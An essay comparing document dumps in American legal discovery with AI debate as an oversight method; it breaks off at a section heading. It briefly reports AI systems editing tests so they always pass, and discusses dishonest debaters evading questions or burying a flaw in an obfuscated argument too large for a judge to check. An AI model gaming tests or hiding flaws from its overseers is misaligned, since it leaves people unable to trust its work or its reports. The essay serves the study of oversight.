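# Document Dumps and Unequal Resources in Legal Discovery, and What They Teach the Design of AI Debate

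## What are legal discovery and AI debate, and why compare them?

Discovery is the pretrial stage of an American civil lawsuit in which each side can require the other to hand over documents and answer questions. AI debate is a proposed way to train or check AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge less capable than either decides which one wins. The two processes share a weakness. In what lawyers call a document dump, a party to a lawsuit can hand over so many documents, or such disordered ones, that its opponent cannot afford to find what matters. An AI debater can likewise make an argument so large that its opponent lacks the resources to check it.

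### How discovery works

Suppose a bus company believes that a brake maker knowingly sold it faulty brakes. The bus company files a complaint. The U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that a complaint describes the injury, says how the defendant caused it, and asks the court for money or an order to stop the harmful conduct. At this point the bus company may have little more than a suspicion. Any proof of what the brake maker knew is in the brake maker's own email.

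Discovery exists for this situation. The LSU Law Center's *Civil Discovery* gives its purpose as letting both litigants get at the facts, and adds that in most civil litigation it takes up most of the time from the complaint until the case is ready for trial. The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Civil Actions* lists the tools as written questions that the other side must answer under oath, requests for documents, requests to admit or deny statements, and depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness in person before the trial. Document dumps arise from the requests for documents, which now cover emails, texts and social media posts.

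The side that asks is the requesting party and the side that must answer is the responding party. Most litigants are both at different times, since the brake maker will also want the bus company's maintenance records. A responding party searches its files and accounts, and its lawyers then review the results to decide which documents are relevant and which they may withhold under privilege. Privilege chiefly covers communications between lawyer and client, and it exists to protect that relationship, not to help find the truth, which it sometimes hinders. The remaining documents go to the other side as the production, and the requesting party's lawyers begin a second review to find the few that matter. The federal rule, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 26*, lets a party request any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. *How We Got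 Here* (2018), a history of the rules on who pays for discovery, describes lawyers examining thousands and sometimes millions of documents, very few of which were used at trial.

Two default rules determine who pays for discovery. The first is that the responding party bears the cost of answering. The U.S. Supreme Court stated this presumption in *Oppenheimer Fund v. Sanders* (1978), and added that a court may protect a party from undue expense, for instance by making the requesting party pay. The case concerned a bill of about $16,000 for compiling a list of shareholders. The Court held that the discovery rules did not govern that task, and mentioned the presumption only as a rough analogy. *How We Got Here* calls the decision "unfortunate and not very thoughtful" because the Court did not consider how a requesting party might use the power to run up someone else's costs. The presumption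 has survived anyway. The committee note to the 2015 amendments, quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), says courts should continue to assume it.

The second default is that each side usually pays its own lawyers, win or lose, according to the law firm Harris Sliwoski's *United States Litigation Guide for Foreign Companies*. Under a "loser pays" system, the winner could recover some of that money, but *Allocating the Costs of Discovery*, from IAALS, a research institute on the American legal system, considers the United States unlikely to adopt one. So the brake maker pays to find and hand over documents, the bus company pays to read them, and neither can count on getting the money back even if it wins.

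Few of these cases end in a trial. Federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and only 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. In 1990 the share was 4.3%. Most cases settle, but far fewer than the 95% that many accounts give. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, trained software to read the docket sheets of 346,916 federal cases filed in 2016 and 2017, and found that the parties had resolved the dispute between themselves, wholly or in part, in about 57%. They trace the 95% figure to studies that subtracted trials from filings and counted the remainder as settlements, including cases that a court had dismissed or decided on paper. When a case settles, the parties rather than a jury weigh what discovery turned up, as they agree on a price.

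No official reads the produced documents on the court's behalf. An American court mostly rules on the disputes that the parties bring to it and leaves the searching to them. Trials work the same way, with the opposing lawyer objecting to an improper question and the court ruling on the objection. The adversary system depends on each side finding the weaknesses in the other's case and showing them to whoever decides. Each side has a motive to look for them, but whether it can do so depends on how much the search costs.

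### How AI debate works

People who train AI systems reward them for good answers, so someone has to be able to tell which answers are good. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. In training environments with even slight mistakes in their setup, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass, and leave the actual problem unsolved. A reviewer who sees only that the tests passed rewards the cheating. Human reviewers working unaided can catch less as tasks get harder.

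Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an answer in 2018. Two models receive the same question and each states its answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Training pushes the models toward whatever wins, and the same model can play both sides. To defend its answer, a debater breaks it into subclaims, smaller claims that together support it. The opponent picks one to challenge as false, and the debaters argue about that one alone. They repeat this process until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to check directly. The opponent can win by refuting a single subclaim. The proposal assumes that, in front of a reasonable judge, lying is harder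 than refuting a lie.

For example, two debaters might disagree about an AI system's rewrite of 4,000 lines of a shop's payment software. The first claims that the new version runs faster and otherwise behaves exactly as before, and points out that every test passes. The judge is a programmer with ten minutes to spare, which isn't enough time to read 4,000 lines. The second debater replies that the refund test passes only because the rewrite changed the test. The first admits the change but says it corrected a typing error. The second answers that the old test required a $10.00 refund on a $10.00 purchase, while the new one accepts $9.99. The judge now only has to compare two lines in one file.

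The 2018 proposal included a small experiment. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, an image classifier. Each program argued for a different digit by revealing one pixel at a time. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. When the two programs chose the six pixels in a debate, the side with the right digit won 88.9% of the time. That is a large gain for a weak judge, but good replies were easy to find because the picture was tiny and each program could play out ten thousand continuations before every move.

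The more ambitious argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The argument treats the judge as a computer that can do only quick computations, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. If a single AI system gives this judge an answer and the judge checks it alone, the judge can settle the problems in a class called NP. In these problems, a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, even if the proof is very hard to find. A standard example asks whether any setting of the variables in a long logical formula makes the formula true. Finding such a setting may take a very long time, but the judge can quickly check a proposed one by plugging it in.

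An opponent extends the judge's reach a good deal further. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the condition for an answer y to a question x to be correct as a chain:

∃c₁ ∀c₂ … ∃c₂ₙ₋₁ ∀c₂ₙ : v(x, y, c₁, …, c₂ₙ) = true

Here v is the judge's quick check of the finished debate and each c is one statement. The formula means that there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on, such that the judge finds for the answer at the end. Each "there is" is a turn for the debater who proposed the answer, and each "whatever" is a turn for its opponent. The proposer can therefore always win if its answer is right, but a good enough opponent can always beat it if the answer is wrong. When the number of turns can grow with the size of the question (again as a fixed power), the problems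 a judge can settle this way are exactly the class PSPACE, which is all the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and computer scientists believe it is vastly larger.

Being a "good enough opponent" can require an impractical amount of computation. Suppose a debate runs to twenty statements, ten from each side, with ten plausible things to say at every turn. That makes 10²⁰ possible debates, of which the judge reads one. To be sure of its opening, the first debater needs a good reply to everything its opponent might say. Even if it finds the right reply immediately every time, it must follow 10¹⁰ debates, or ten billion, to the end, unless it knows a shortcut. The theorem reduces the judge's work by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computation, which no real debater has. Li and colleagues accordingly describe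 the 2018 protocol as one for "computationally unbounded provers". Lechner and colleagues doubt that any AI system, however capable, will solve even the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone those of PSPACE. Where a system appears to do so, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that arise in practice. If they are right, PSPACE describes what the rules would allow perfect players to achieve, and is a poor guide to what a judge can expect from real ones.

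### The premise they share

When debaters have limited resources, AI debate resembles a lawsuit. The judge will not check the whole argument, just as a court will not read every document produced in discovery, and each relies on the opponent to point out the part that matters. Either system is reliable only if the opponent has the resources to find the flaw.

A team at OpenAI ran into this premise in 2019 while testing debate with human debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the team wanted judges to pick correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They concluded that the honest debater must be able to focus on the flawed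 part of the other's argument and make that part decide the debate. In their early free-form debates this often failed, because the dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. Stricter rules helped against this evasion, but a debater can use them to press on a weak point only if they know where it is. The rules therefore don't help the honest debater against what researchers call an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find with a feasible amount of effort.

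Suppose one email in a production of a million documents proves what the brake maker knew. If the bus company can pay to review only 10,000 documents and has no idea where to look, it has a 1 in 100 chance of finding that email. A debater with enough computation to check 10,000 of a million subclaims, exactly one of which is false, has the same chance of finding the false one. Real lawyers and models search better than blindly, so their odds are better than this, but the odds still worsen as the number of documents or subclaims grows and the number they can check stays the same.

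Lawyers have compared AI debate with the courts before, but they looked at trial rather than discovery. Cullen O'Keefe's *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* covers the rules on what a fact-finder, usually a jury, may hear at trial. Relevant evidence is admitted by default, and most of evidence law consists of exceptions. Courts restrict evidence of a person's character, statements made out of court and a witness's past convictions, and they can exclude any evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Many of these exceptions exist because fact-finders are fallible. O'Keefe suggests that designers of AI debate could adopt some of them, by training debaters not to make certain kinds of argument or by having a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees them. A summary published with O'Keefe's post describes this as sensible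 but cautions that rules built for questions of guilt and innocence may not all apply to AI debate.

O'Keefe's proposal protects the person who decides. Discovery raises a separate difficulty, which is what the opponent must read before anyone makes a decision. Discovery also covers more than the evidence admissible at trial. Under the rule that the Supreme Court quoted in *Oppenheimer*, a party could not refuse a request merely because the material would be inadmissible, so long as it seemed likely to lead to admissible evidence. Evidence law does have a provision against wasting time and repeating proof, but it saves time at trial, not in discovery. Similarly, a mediator who removes misleading arguments from an AI debate does little to help a debater that used up its computation before it found what to object to. Discovery is the closer model for that problem, and its parts correspond to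 those of AI debate as follows.

| In discovery | In AI debate |
|---|---|
| The production | The whole argument, with all its subclaims |
| A document | A subclaim |
| The damaging document | The flaw |
| Hours of review | Computation spent on checking |
| The requesting party, reading what it received | The debater checking its opponent's argument |
| The court or jury | The judge |

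## How does a party bury its opponent in documents, and how do courts respond?

A document dump is a less risky way to hide a damaging document than destroying it or leaving it out of the production, both of which courts punish when they find out. Because the document is in the production, the party can say it answered the request, and the opponent has to find the document at its own expense.

### The tactics

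The crudest method is to hand over too much. In *Felman*, a 2010 case in West Virginia, the plaintiff admitted that nearly 30% of its production was irrelevant. *Data Dumps* (Nelson and Simek, 2011) reports that the production included car and camera manuals and personal photographs, though a software fault may explain part of it. In a larger North Carolina case, the defendants delivered two hard drives holding about 3.5 million documents (Gale, 2012, *Blythe v. Bell*). When they later removed the duplicates and irrelevant files, about 300,000 documents remained, or roughly one in twelve.

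Removing the order from a production can do as much harm as adding documents to it. Lawyers rarely read a large production from start to finish. They sort it by sender and date and search it for words, and for that they need metadata, the information a computer stores about a file, such as who sent an email and when. By the plaintiffs' account, the emails in *Blythe* came without senders or recipients and separated from their attachments, which could be matched to them only by date and time stamps. The plaintiffs could search the names of the files but not their contents, unless they opened each file and ran every search again inside it. In *Pass & Seymour, Inc. v. Hubbell Inc* (Peebles, 2008), a patent dispute, the plaintiff answered 72 requests with 405,367 pages in 202 unlabeled folders, about 2,000 pages a folder, though software could at least make those pages searchable.

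A responding party can also merge its documents. In *Flynn v. Love*, a 2023 Nevada case summarized by the law firm Sidley, the defendants complained of single PDF files as long as 2,625 pages. A merged file has one name and one date, so a reviewer can't sort its contents and has to work out where each document ends and the next begins. Converting text to images makes review even harder, because a computer can't search an image of a page without first converting it back to text. A party complained of this in *Pincus v. MJ Connections*, decided in New York in April 2025. The court wrote of a "dump truck" production and, as EDRM reports, ordered the responding party to produce the documents again.

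Some parties leave their opponent to search for the documents instead of producing them. Before he sent the PDFs, the plaintiff in *Flynn* had offered the other side 30 boxes of paper in a storage shed, without saying where the shed was. Parties now do the same with databases. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices financial markets, gave a defendant in one of its lawsuits 1.7 million records and told the defendant to search them for the relevant evidence. Nelson and Simek put the total at 10.6 million pages. The court called that search an undue hardship and told the agency to follow the rules.

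A party can bury its opponent by delivering documents late, even if every document belongs in the production. In *Murphy v. Piper* (2018), a case in Minnesota's federal district court, a state agency delivered 169,476 documents, or 2.6 million pages, 38 days before discovery closed. To finish in time, the plaintiffs would have had to read about 68,000 pages a day while also questioning witnesses.

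The responding party uses all of these tactics. The requesting party can also demand so much that the other side runs out of money answering. The American tobacco companies are the best-documented example. *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc* (Lechner, 1993), a ruling of the federal court in New Jersey, quotes a 1988 memo by J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, written after plaintiffs in California dropped nine smoking cases. Jordan credited the company's aggressive approach to depositions and to discovery in general, which made such suits "extremely burdensome and expensive" for the plaintiffs' lawyers. Paraphrasing General Patton, he wrote that the company had won by "making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money, without spending all of its own.

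Susan Haines sued cigarette companies over the death of Peter Rossi, a smoker, from lung cancer. Her lawyers and two other firms had brought eight such cases over ten years, and they reported $1.2 million in expenses and more than $5 million in unpaid staff time. In those cases the companies had questioned witnesses on 292 days, including 22 days with one of the plaintiffs' experts, while the plaintiffs had questioned witnesses on 107. The firms had won only one verdict, for $400,000. Discovery did not account for all of the expenses and staff time, since one case took four months to try and then went through years of appeals. Haines's lawyers wanted to quit, but she objected and asked the court to limit the companies' discovery instead.

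The court refused to let the lawyers withdraw from the case. It called the attitude in the Jordan memo "intolerable", if the defendants really held it, and said it was at odds with the purpose of the federal rules. But the motion concerned only the lawyers' request to withdraw, so the ruling bound only them, and they had been running out of money.

Not every document dump is deliberate, but the opponent has just as much to read either way. The consultant who prepared the hard drives in *Blythe* had never worked on electronic discovery for a lawsuit, and his earlier jobs included truck driver and respiratory therapist. Nobody checked his work. The president of the company that hired him testified that it was "the company's decision not to review it period", and described the company as an open book. Nelson and Simek, who run a legal technology firm, point out that lawyers and vendors both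 earn more when the volume stays large. They guess that incompetence and greed each account for about half of sloppy work, but say they are relying only on their own experience.

### The rules against dumping

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs document requests in federal civil cases, and paragraph 34(b)(2)(E) is aimed at document dumps. The requesting party describes the categories of documents it wants and may name a form for electronic files. The responding party must either produce the documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organize and label them to match the categories in the request. If the request named no form for electronic files, the responding party must produce them in the form in which it ordinarily maintains them or in another reasonably usable form. It need not produce the same file in more than one form. The parties can agree to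 other arrangements, or a court can order them, according to the text in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 34*.

Lawyers often confuse the duty to organize documents with the duty to produce them in the right form. Grewal (2014), in *Venture Corporation Ltd. v. Barrett*, complained of having to explain the rule "over and over again", even to experienced counsel. Two companies named Venture had sued James Barrett over who owned three patents on air-monitoring equipment. Barrett asked for documents labeled by request. The companies sent about 41,000 pages, by flash drive and email, in folders with no index. They said Barrett had agreed by telephone to accept PDFs and original files in bulk, which he denied. The court found their evidence of an agreement weak, and added that an agreement would not have helped them because it would have settled only the form. The companies would still have had to show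 that the files came in the order they were kept in.

The party that produces the documents bears that burden, and its word alone isn't enough. Under the test Grewal took from *Pass & Seymour*, the party should at least say who each document came from, whether it was on paper or in electronic form, and what filing system it came from, and give an assurance that the documents are still in their original order. With these facts, an outsider can use the company's filing system much as an employee would. The bus company in the last section could go straight to the files of the brake maker's test engineers without searching the canteen accounts.

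On a literal reading of Rule 34, a party with a chaotic filing system can hand over its files in that state if it chooses the first option, producing documents as it ordinarily keeps them. In a suit brought by Kodak, Sony argued that Kodak's electronic production had too little indexing for anyone to find the relevant documents, which shifted the work of discovery onto Sony. According to K&L Gates' *Court Denies Motion to Compel Plaintiff to Correlate Information Produced Electronically*, the court rejected this argument because Kodak had produced the documents as it kept them, nothing in the record contradicted this, and the rule required no more. eDiscovery Today's *No Further Organizing Needed for Production, Court Rules* (2024) describes a similarly literal ruling. The defendants had produced mirror images of their files, and the court found nothing in Rule 34 that requires a party to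 organize documents it has produced as it ordinarily keeps them.

An older case seems to close this loophole, though it concerned a different excuse. A child was severely burned when a pair of pajamas caught fire, and the family's lawyers asked Sears, the retailer, for its records of similar complaints. Sears replied that it filed claims by the claimant's name, not by product, so finding the pajama fires would mean going through every claim. It offered to pay for the plaintiff's lawyer to travel to Chicago and look. Julian (1976), in *Kozlowski v. Sears, Roebuck & Co*, refused to let a company excuse itself with a filing system that "conceals rather than discloses" relevant records, and noted that the plaintiff was poor and had no control over how Sears kept its files.

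Sears, however, was trying to avoid producing the records at all. It did not claim to have produced them in their usual order, and it could not have relied on that option, which entered the federal rule only in 1980, as the Maine Judicial Branch notes. *Kozlowski* therefore supports the view that a party should bear the cost of its own bad filing, but it doesn't settle what "usual course of business" means. Some courts have applied a similar view to the later rule. In *J White L.C. v. Wiseman*, Bennett (2020) relied on an earlier Florida ruling to hold that a party producing voluminous documents must arrange them so that the other side can tell, with reasonable effort, which ones answer its requests. That would have helped Sony, but whether a requesting party gets such help depends on the court.

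Courts also have to decide how far the choice of how to order documents applies to electronic files, since the rule has a separate provision for their form. Kilpatrick's *E-Discovery Lessons from Sievert Electric Service & Sales Co. v. Storako* (2025) describes an Illinois case in which a company argued that it owed its opponent no "road map" to an electronic production. Sidley's *Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2025) reports that, in what appears to be the same case, the court told the defendants to organize their electronic files by request. It also reports that a federal court in Vermont enforced the organizing requirement that year.

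Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign every discovery request, response and objection. By signing, the lawyer certifies a belief, formed after a reasonable inquiry, that the paper is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose such as harassment, delay or needless expense, and is not unreasonably burdensome for the case. If a lawyer violates this requirement without substantial justification, the court must sanction the lawyer, the client or both. As written, the rule covers the tobacco companies' strategy as well as the document dump, because it applies to requests as well as responses. But it is hard to prove what the lawyer knew and intended, because a production too large to read looks much the same whether it came from malice, haste or an honest fear of leaving something out.

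Most disputes over dumps go through Rule 37, which has two stages. First, a party that gets an inadequate production can ask the court to compel a proper one. If it wins, the court must normally make the other side pay the reasonable cost of the motion, unless that side's resistance was substantially justified or other circumstances would make the payment unjust. Second, if a party disobeys an order, the court can impose severe sanctions. It may treat disputed facts as proved, bar the party from using certain evidence, strike its claims or defenses, halt the case, dismiss it, enter a default judgment against the party, or hold it in contempt. A party that dumps documents for the first time, with no order yet in force, faces little risk of these sanctions.

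### When a large production is not a dump

The plaintiffs in *Murphy* asked the court to sanction the state agency for its late delivery of 2.6 million pages by reopening depositions and barring the agency from using any of those documents that it left out of a narrower version. The court denied both requests and objected even to the phrase "document dump". It saw no evidence that the agency had intended to mix a mass of irrelevant documents with the relevant ones. In its cover letter, the agency had identified which requests some of the documents answered and which documents came from the plaintiffs' own search terms.

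The court thought the plaintiffs should have expected a large production. They had fought for documents going back to 2009, over the agency's objections. They knew a "substantial production" was on its way but never asked how large it would be, and they did not seek more time for depositions when it arrived. They had relied on an earlier figure of about 70,000 documents. The court said that figure appeared to count matches in certain employees' email, and that the agency had offered it to show how heavy the burden would be, not to promise a total. The scheduling order set no date by which most of the documents had to arrive, so the agency had not clearly broken it. The court faulted the agency for giving so little warning, but concluded that the plaintiffs had received what they asked for.

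One of its reasons was that the plaintiffs had not named a single document about which they needed to question a witness again. At the hearing, nine weeks after the delivery, they had not yet reviewed the documents. That reason is hard on a party that can't read a production in time, because such a party usually can't say what it missed. But by the hearing the agency had also sent the narrower set, without duplicates or anything from before 2016, and the plaintiffs might have found an example or two in it.

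*Murphy* distinguishes a dump from a large production by relevance and intent, but neither affects how long the pages take to read. A requesting party that wants to be sure of getting the damaging email has to word its requests broadly. It may then receive more than it can read and have no ground for complaint.

### Prosecutors and the open file

Criminal cases raise the same problem with more at stake. The Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors may not withhold evidence favorable to the defendant. Prosecutors can pick out that evidence and hand it over, or they can open their whole file and leave the defense to find it. Defense lawyers told Nelson and Simek that prosecutors were opening the whole file, and that this buried the helpful evidence in a large volume of data. In the 2008 prosecution of a man named Stevens, the defense complained of thousands of documents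 in an "undifferentiated mass" in which no one could tell where one ended and another began.

The leading ruling came out of the collapse of the energy company Enron. At the trial stage, in *United States v. Causey* (2005), the defendants said that the government was burying them in paper by making them review an open file of over 80 million pages. By the time Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, appealed his conviction, the file had grown to several hundred million pages. Skilling argued that the government had in effect suppressed evidence, because scores of lawyers working around the clock would have needed several years to read the file and the government had never pointed him to a single helpful document.

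The Fifth Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, disagreed in *United States v. Skilling*. Prosecutors generally have no duty to direct a defendant to helpful evidence within a larger body of disclosed evidence. The court found little case law on whether an open file could be too big, and thought that the outcomes depended on what else the government had done. In Skilling's case, the file was electronic and searchable. The government had also picked out a set of "hot documents" that mattered to its own case or might help Skilling's, made indexes to these and others, and given Skilling access to databases from earlier Enron litigation. There was no evidence that it had found something helpful to Skilling and left it in the file without pointing it out.

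The court said prosecutors might still raise serious problems under *Brady* by padding a file with pointless material to frustrate the defense, or by making a file unduly hard to use. The government also may not hide a helpful document that it knows about. All three would be signs of bad faith. In 2011 a New York court applied the same reasoning in *United States v. Ohle*, as K&L Gates' *United States v. Ohle III* (2011) reports. The defendants called the government's database "unduly onerous to access". The court answered that both sides had equal access to it and were equally likely to find whatever helped the defense.

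Equal access is a sensible test for dishonesty, because prosecutors can hardly be hiding a document if they know no more than the defense about where it is. But it doesn't help a defendant who can't afford to search, and Skilling's complaint was about resources. It also leaves prosecutors who never looked for helpful evidence in a safer position than those who found some and kept quiet. If neither side finds the document, the jury decides without it, whoever was at fault. An obfuscated argument similarly leaves the judge of an AI debate to decide without the information they need.

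### What the victim gets

A civil litigant who has received a document dump can go to court and often wins, but the remedy is usually just a second production. The following cases show how much the litigant had endured by then and what penalties the other side faced.

| Case | What came first | What the court ordered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Venture v. Barrett* | Barrett took depositions without an index, asked again, then filed a motion | Organize the documents or explain the filing system, and supply searchable text and metadata, in 21 days | None |
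| *J White v. Wiseman* | A faulty production, then an incomplete replacement with page numbers that did not match | Complete, number and index the production in 30 days | None, with a warning |
| *Flynn v. Love* | The storage shed, an order that the plaintiff ignored, and a second motion | Search the files and organize the documents by request in 30 days | Legal fees for the motion |
| *Blythe v. Bell* | Seven months of inadequate answers, a motion, and two unusable hard drives | The defendants could not have the drives back | Loss of privilege |
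| *Kozlowski v. Sears* | Two court orders in the year after the request | Nothing further | Judgment against Sears on liability |

The court refused Barrett's request for legal fees because it thought he had contributed to the mess. He had insisted throughout that Rule 34 always requires labels, when it lets the other side choose, and he had been slow to bring his motion. The court in *J White* held that whoever caused the disorder should fix it. It also declined to award fees, though not because of the requesting party's conduct. It reasoned that Rule 34 doesn't say how to organize a corrected production, and that the lawyer who had resisted the motion had since left the case.

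A successful request for fees under Rule 37(a) covers only the cost of the motion, not the hours that lawyers had already spent on the bad production. In *Blythe* the plaintiffs could not load the second drive into their software, so they split its contents into nineteen parts and ran them on five computers for four days before anyone could start to read. The lost time can matter more than the money. Barrett had already questioned his witnesses when the court ordered the companies to explain what they had sent him.

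A first dump is tempting for the producing party. It works if the opponent doesn't complain. If the opponent complains and wins, the producing party must do what the rule already required and perhaps pay for one motion. It must also pay for the second production, and the court will have less patience with it next time. eDiscovery Today's *Coercive Sanctions Ordered by Court* (2026) describes a case in which repeated failures led to sanctions, *Mueller v. City of East St. Louis*, decided in February 2026. The defendants had repeatedly answered requests late or incompletely. The plaintiffs had already gone to court once to compel answers, and sanctions followed only when the failures continued. The offense was delay rather than a dump, but the sequence was the same as in *Flynn*.

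Two of the penalties in the table were severe, and both came before any trial. Sears was found liable because it had deliberately disobeyed a court order. The defendants in *Blythe* lost privilege over about 1,700 emails to or from their own lawyers' firm, which were among the 3.5 million documents they had sent. They asked for the emails back, but the court refused because nobody had even sampled the drives before sending them. It agreed with an earlier ruling that precautions should increase with the volume of documents, and it did not need to decide whether the disclosure was deliberate. The court in *Felman* had also found that privilege had been lost.

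Loss of privilege is the only penalty here that applies to a first dump without an earlier court order, and it gives the victim something valuable. But it punishes carelessness more than burying. A party that screens out its lawyers' letters and then sends millions of useless documents avoids the penalty. The parties can also make a claw-back agreement beforehand, promising to return privileged documents sent by mistake. These agreements let both sides produce documents faster and more cheaply, but they also weaken the main reason for a party to read what it sends.

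In 2011 Nelson and Simek predicted that sanctions for data dumps would spike very soon. The rulings since then don't appear to show a spike. These rulings are a poor sample of dumps in general, because they cover only disputes that somebody litigated and somebody else thought worth reporting. They leave out dumps where a party couldn't afford to file a motion.

Courts respond much faster to a document dump when they are the ones who have to read it. In *Heinrich v. Ethicon*, a Nevada case from November 2025 about a pelvic implant, the court told the plaintiff to identify which of some 200 documents she believed were no longer confidential, and to file no additional documents. Her lawyers filed 5,890 pages of exhibits and left the court to sort them out. According to Yeary, a lawyer who writes about medical-device cases, the court refused to search through them and struck the whole filing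 except for one spreadsheet. The plaintiff had to pay legal fees, but for using 25 confidential documents in another lawsuit, not for the dump. Unlike a court, a party that receives too many documents in discovery can't safely refuse to read them, because it may miss the one document it needs.

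## Why does it pay to run up an opponent's costs, and does the richer side win?

Because so few lawsuits reach trial, discovery matters mostly through its effect on settlements. A party can get a better settlement by finding evidence, or by making the case more expensive for the other side to continue, regardless of the evidence.

John Setear, then a defense analyst at the RAND Corporation, separated these two gains in a 1989 article that *How We Got Here* quotes at length. The informational benefit of a request is what the requesting party expects to gain from the answer, such as a stronger legal theory or a better estimate of its chances. The impositional benefit is what it expects to gain because answering costs the opponent money. A rational party sends a request whenever the two benefits together exceed the cost of writing it. That cost is very low, since the bus company's lawyer can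 ask for every email about brakes since 1995 in one sentence. Setear used the term "impositional discovery" for requests made mainly to impose costs.

Setear compared discovery requests to weapons that are cheap to use and expensive to answer. *The Shock of Discovery* (Peyre and Olson, 1988) reports on the conference where he presented the argument. According to that report, he saw one force for restraint, the other side's ability to retaliate with requests of its own, but he thought mutual restraint would tend to fail given how litigation actually works.

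Frank Easterbrook, a judge on the federal appeals court in Chicago, replied by explaining why courts don't stop this. Only the requesting party knows why it wants a document, so a judge who sees a request for ten years of email can't tell whether the lawyer expects to find something or just wants the other side to pay for the search. Most judges would rather let some abusive requests through than block a genuine one. Easterbrook called the threat of sanctions "hollow" when judges can't tell the two apart, so he wanted the requesting party to pay automatically, without any finding of bad faith. He also blamed the law for being open-ended. If a plaintiff argues that a drinks company should have used a different container, the containers used abroad become relevant, as do the differences between foreign markets and the American one, and it is hard to say where the inquiry should stop.

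The same difficulty protects a party that answers too fully. *Modern Discovery Practice* (Lamberth, Cooley and colleagues, 1997) describes a failed attempt to punish one. Prison guards had sued the District of Columbia for sex discrimination, and the trial judge, Royce Lamberth, ordered the District to name the witnesses who knew about the case. The District missed its deadline, then listed a thousand names. Two paralegals had spent two weeks copying out every name in the documents and testimony, including those of dead people. Lamberth found bad faith and barred the District from calling any witnesses to the facts. The appeals court unanimously reversed him. It reasoned that the overbroad list might have been an honest attempt to answer, since the guards had asked for "all persons" with knowledge, and that Lamberth should have considered a milder penalty.

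Easterbrook's view has had more influence than its evidence justifies. Lahav (2018), in *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse*, points out that Easterbrook cited no data for his claim that trial courts exercise little control over discovery. The Supreme Court nevertheless relied on the claim in 2007 and 2009, in two decisions that made it easier to dismiss a lawsuit before discovery begins. Jack Weinstein, a trial judge who commented on Setear's paper at the conference, said that in his experience lawyers did not greatly abuse discovery. Running up an opponent's costs may still pay, but the argument about incentives doesn't show that many lawyers do it.

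### How costs change a settlement

In 1994 Cooter and Rubinfeld, in *An Economic Model of Legal Discovery*, worked out how much these costs are worth in bargaining. Suppose the bus company expects a trial to bring it x₁ and to cost it c₁. It will accept no settlement below x₁ − c₁. The brake maker expects to lose x₂ at trial and to spend c₂, so it will pay anything up to x₂ + c₂. If the brake maker's maximum is above the bus company's minimum, both gain by settling, and the model assumes that they meet in the middle. Leaving out the cost of the bargaining itself, the settlement is

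s = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (c₂ − c₁)/2

The first part is the average of what the two sides expect from the court. The second part depends only on which side would spend more, not on the merits.

Say both companies expect a judgment of $100,000 and each would spend $20,000 on the trial. The bus company will take $80,000 or more, the brake maker will pay up to $120,000, and they split the difference and settle at $100,000. If the bus company then threatens to make requests that would cost the brake maker another $30,000 to answer, the brake maker will pay up to $150,000, and the settlement rises to $115,000 before anyone has produced a document. Each extra dollar of discovery cost that a plaintiff credibly threatens to impose therefore raises the settlement by 50 cents. Cooter and Rubinfeld say in a footnote that this holds however the parties divide bargaining power. But under their own general formula,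 a plaintiff strong enough to take 80% of the gains from settling would get 80 cents.

The formula also works in reverse. If the brake maker threatens to deliver documents that would cost the bus company $30,000 to read, the bus company's minimum falls from $80,000 to $50,000, and the settlement drops to $85,000. Lahav criticizes the Supreme Court for worrying only about pressure on defendants, when a defendant can just as easily demand a plaintiff's private email or a psychological examination. If both sides make equal threats, the settlement returns to $100,000. But if the talks fail and both carry out their threats, together they waste $60,000.

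A threat works only if the opponent believes it. Pointless discovery also costs the side that threatens it, so a plaintiff who will sue only once has a reason not to follow through. Cooter and Rubinfeld note that the threatening side must either be able to commit itself in advance or be in court often enough to value a reputation for toughness. R.J. Reynolds, whose lawyer boasted of making an opponent spend all his money, was in court often enough. A document dump needs less commitment because handing over everything can cost less than sorting it. The defendants in *Blythe*, for instance, saved the cost of reviewing their documents.

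Lawyers can also run up costs for their own benefit. A lawyer paid by the hour earns more from a longer fight, and clients have trouble judging how much of the work was necessary. Robert Bone's 2003 book on the economics of civil procedure, which *How We Got Here* summarizes, treats this as a separate cause of excessive discovery. A plaintiffs' lawyer quoted by Lahav said that "you have to feed the tiger first" before opposing lawyers will settle.

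### Making the requesting party pay

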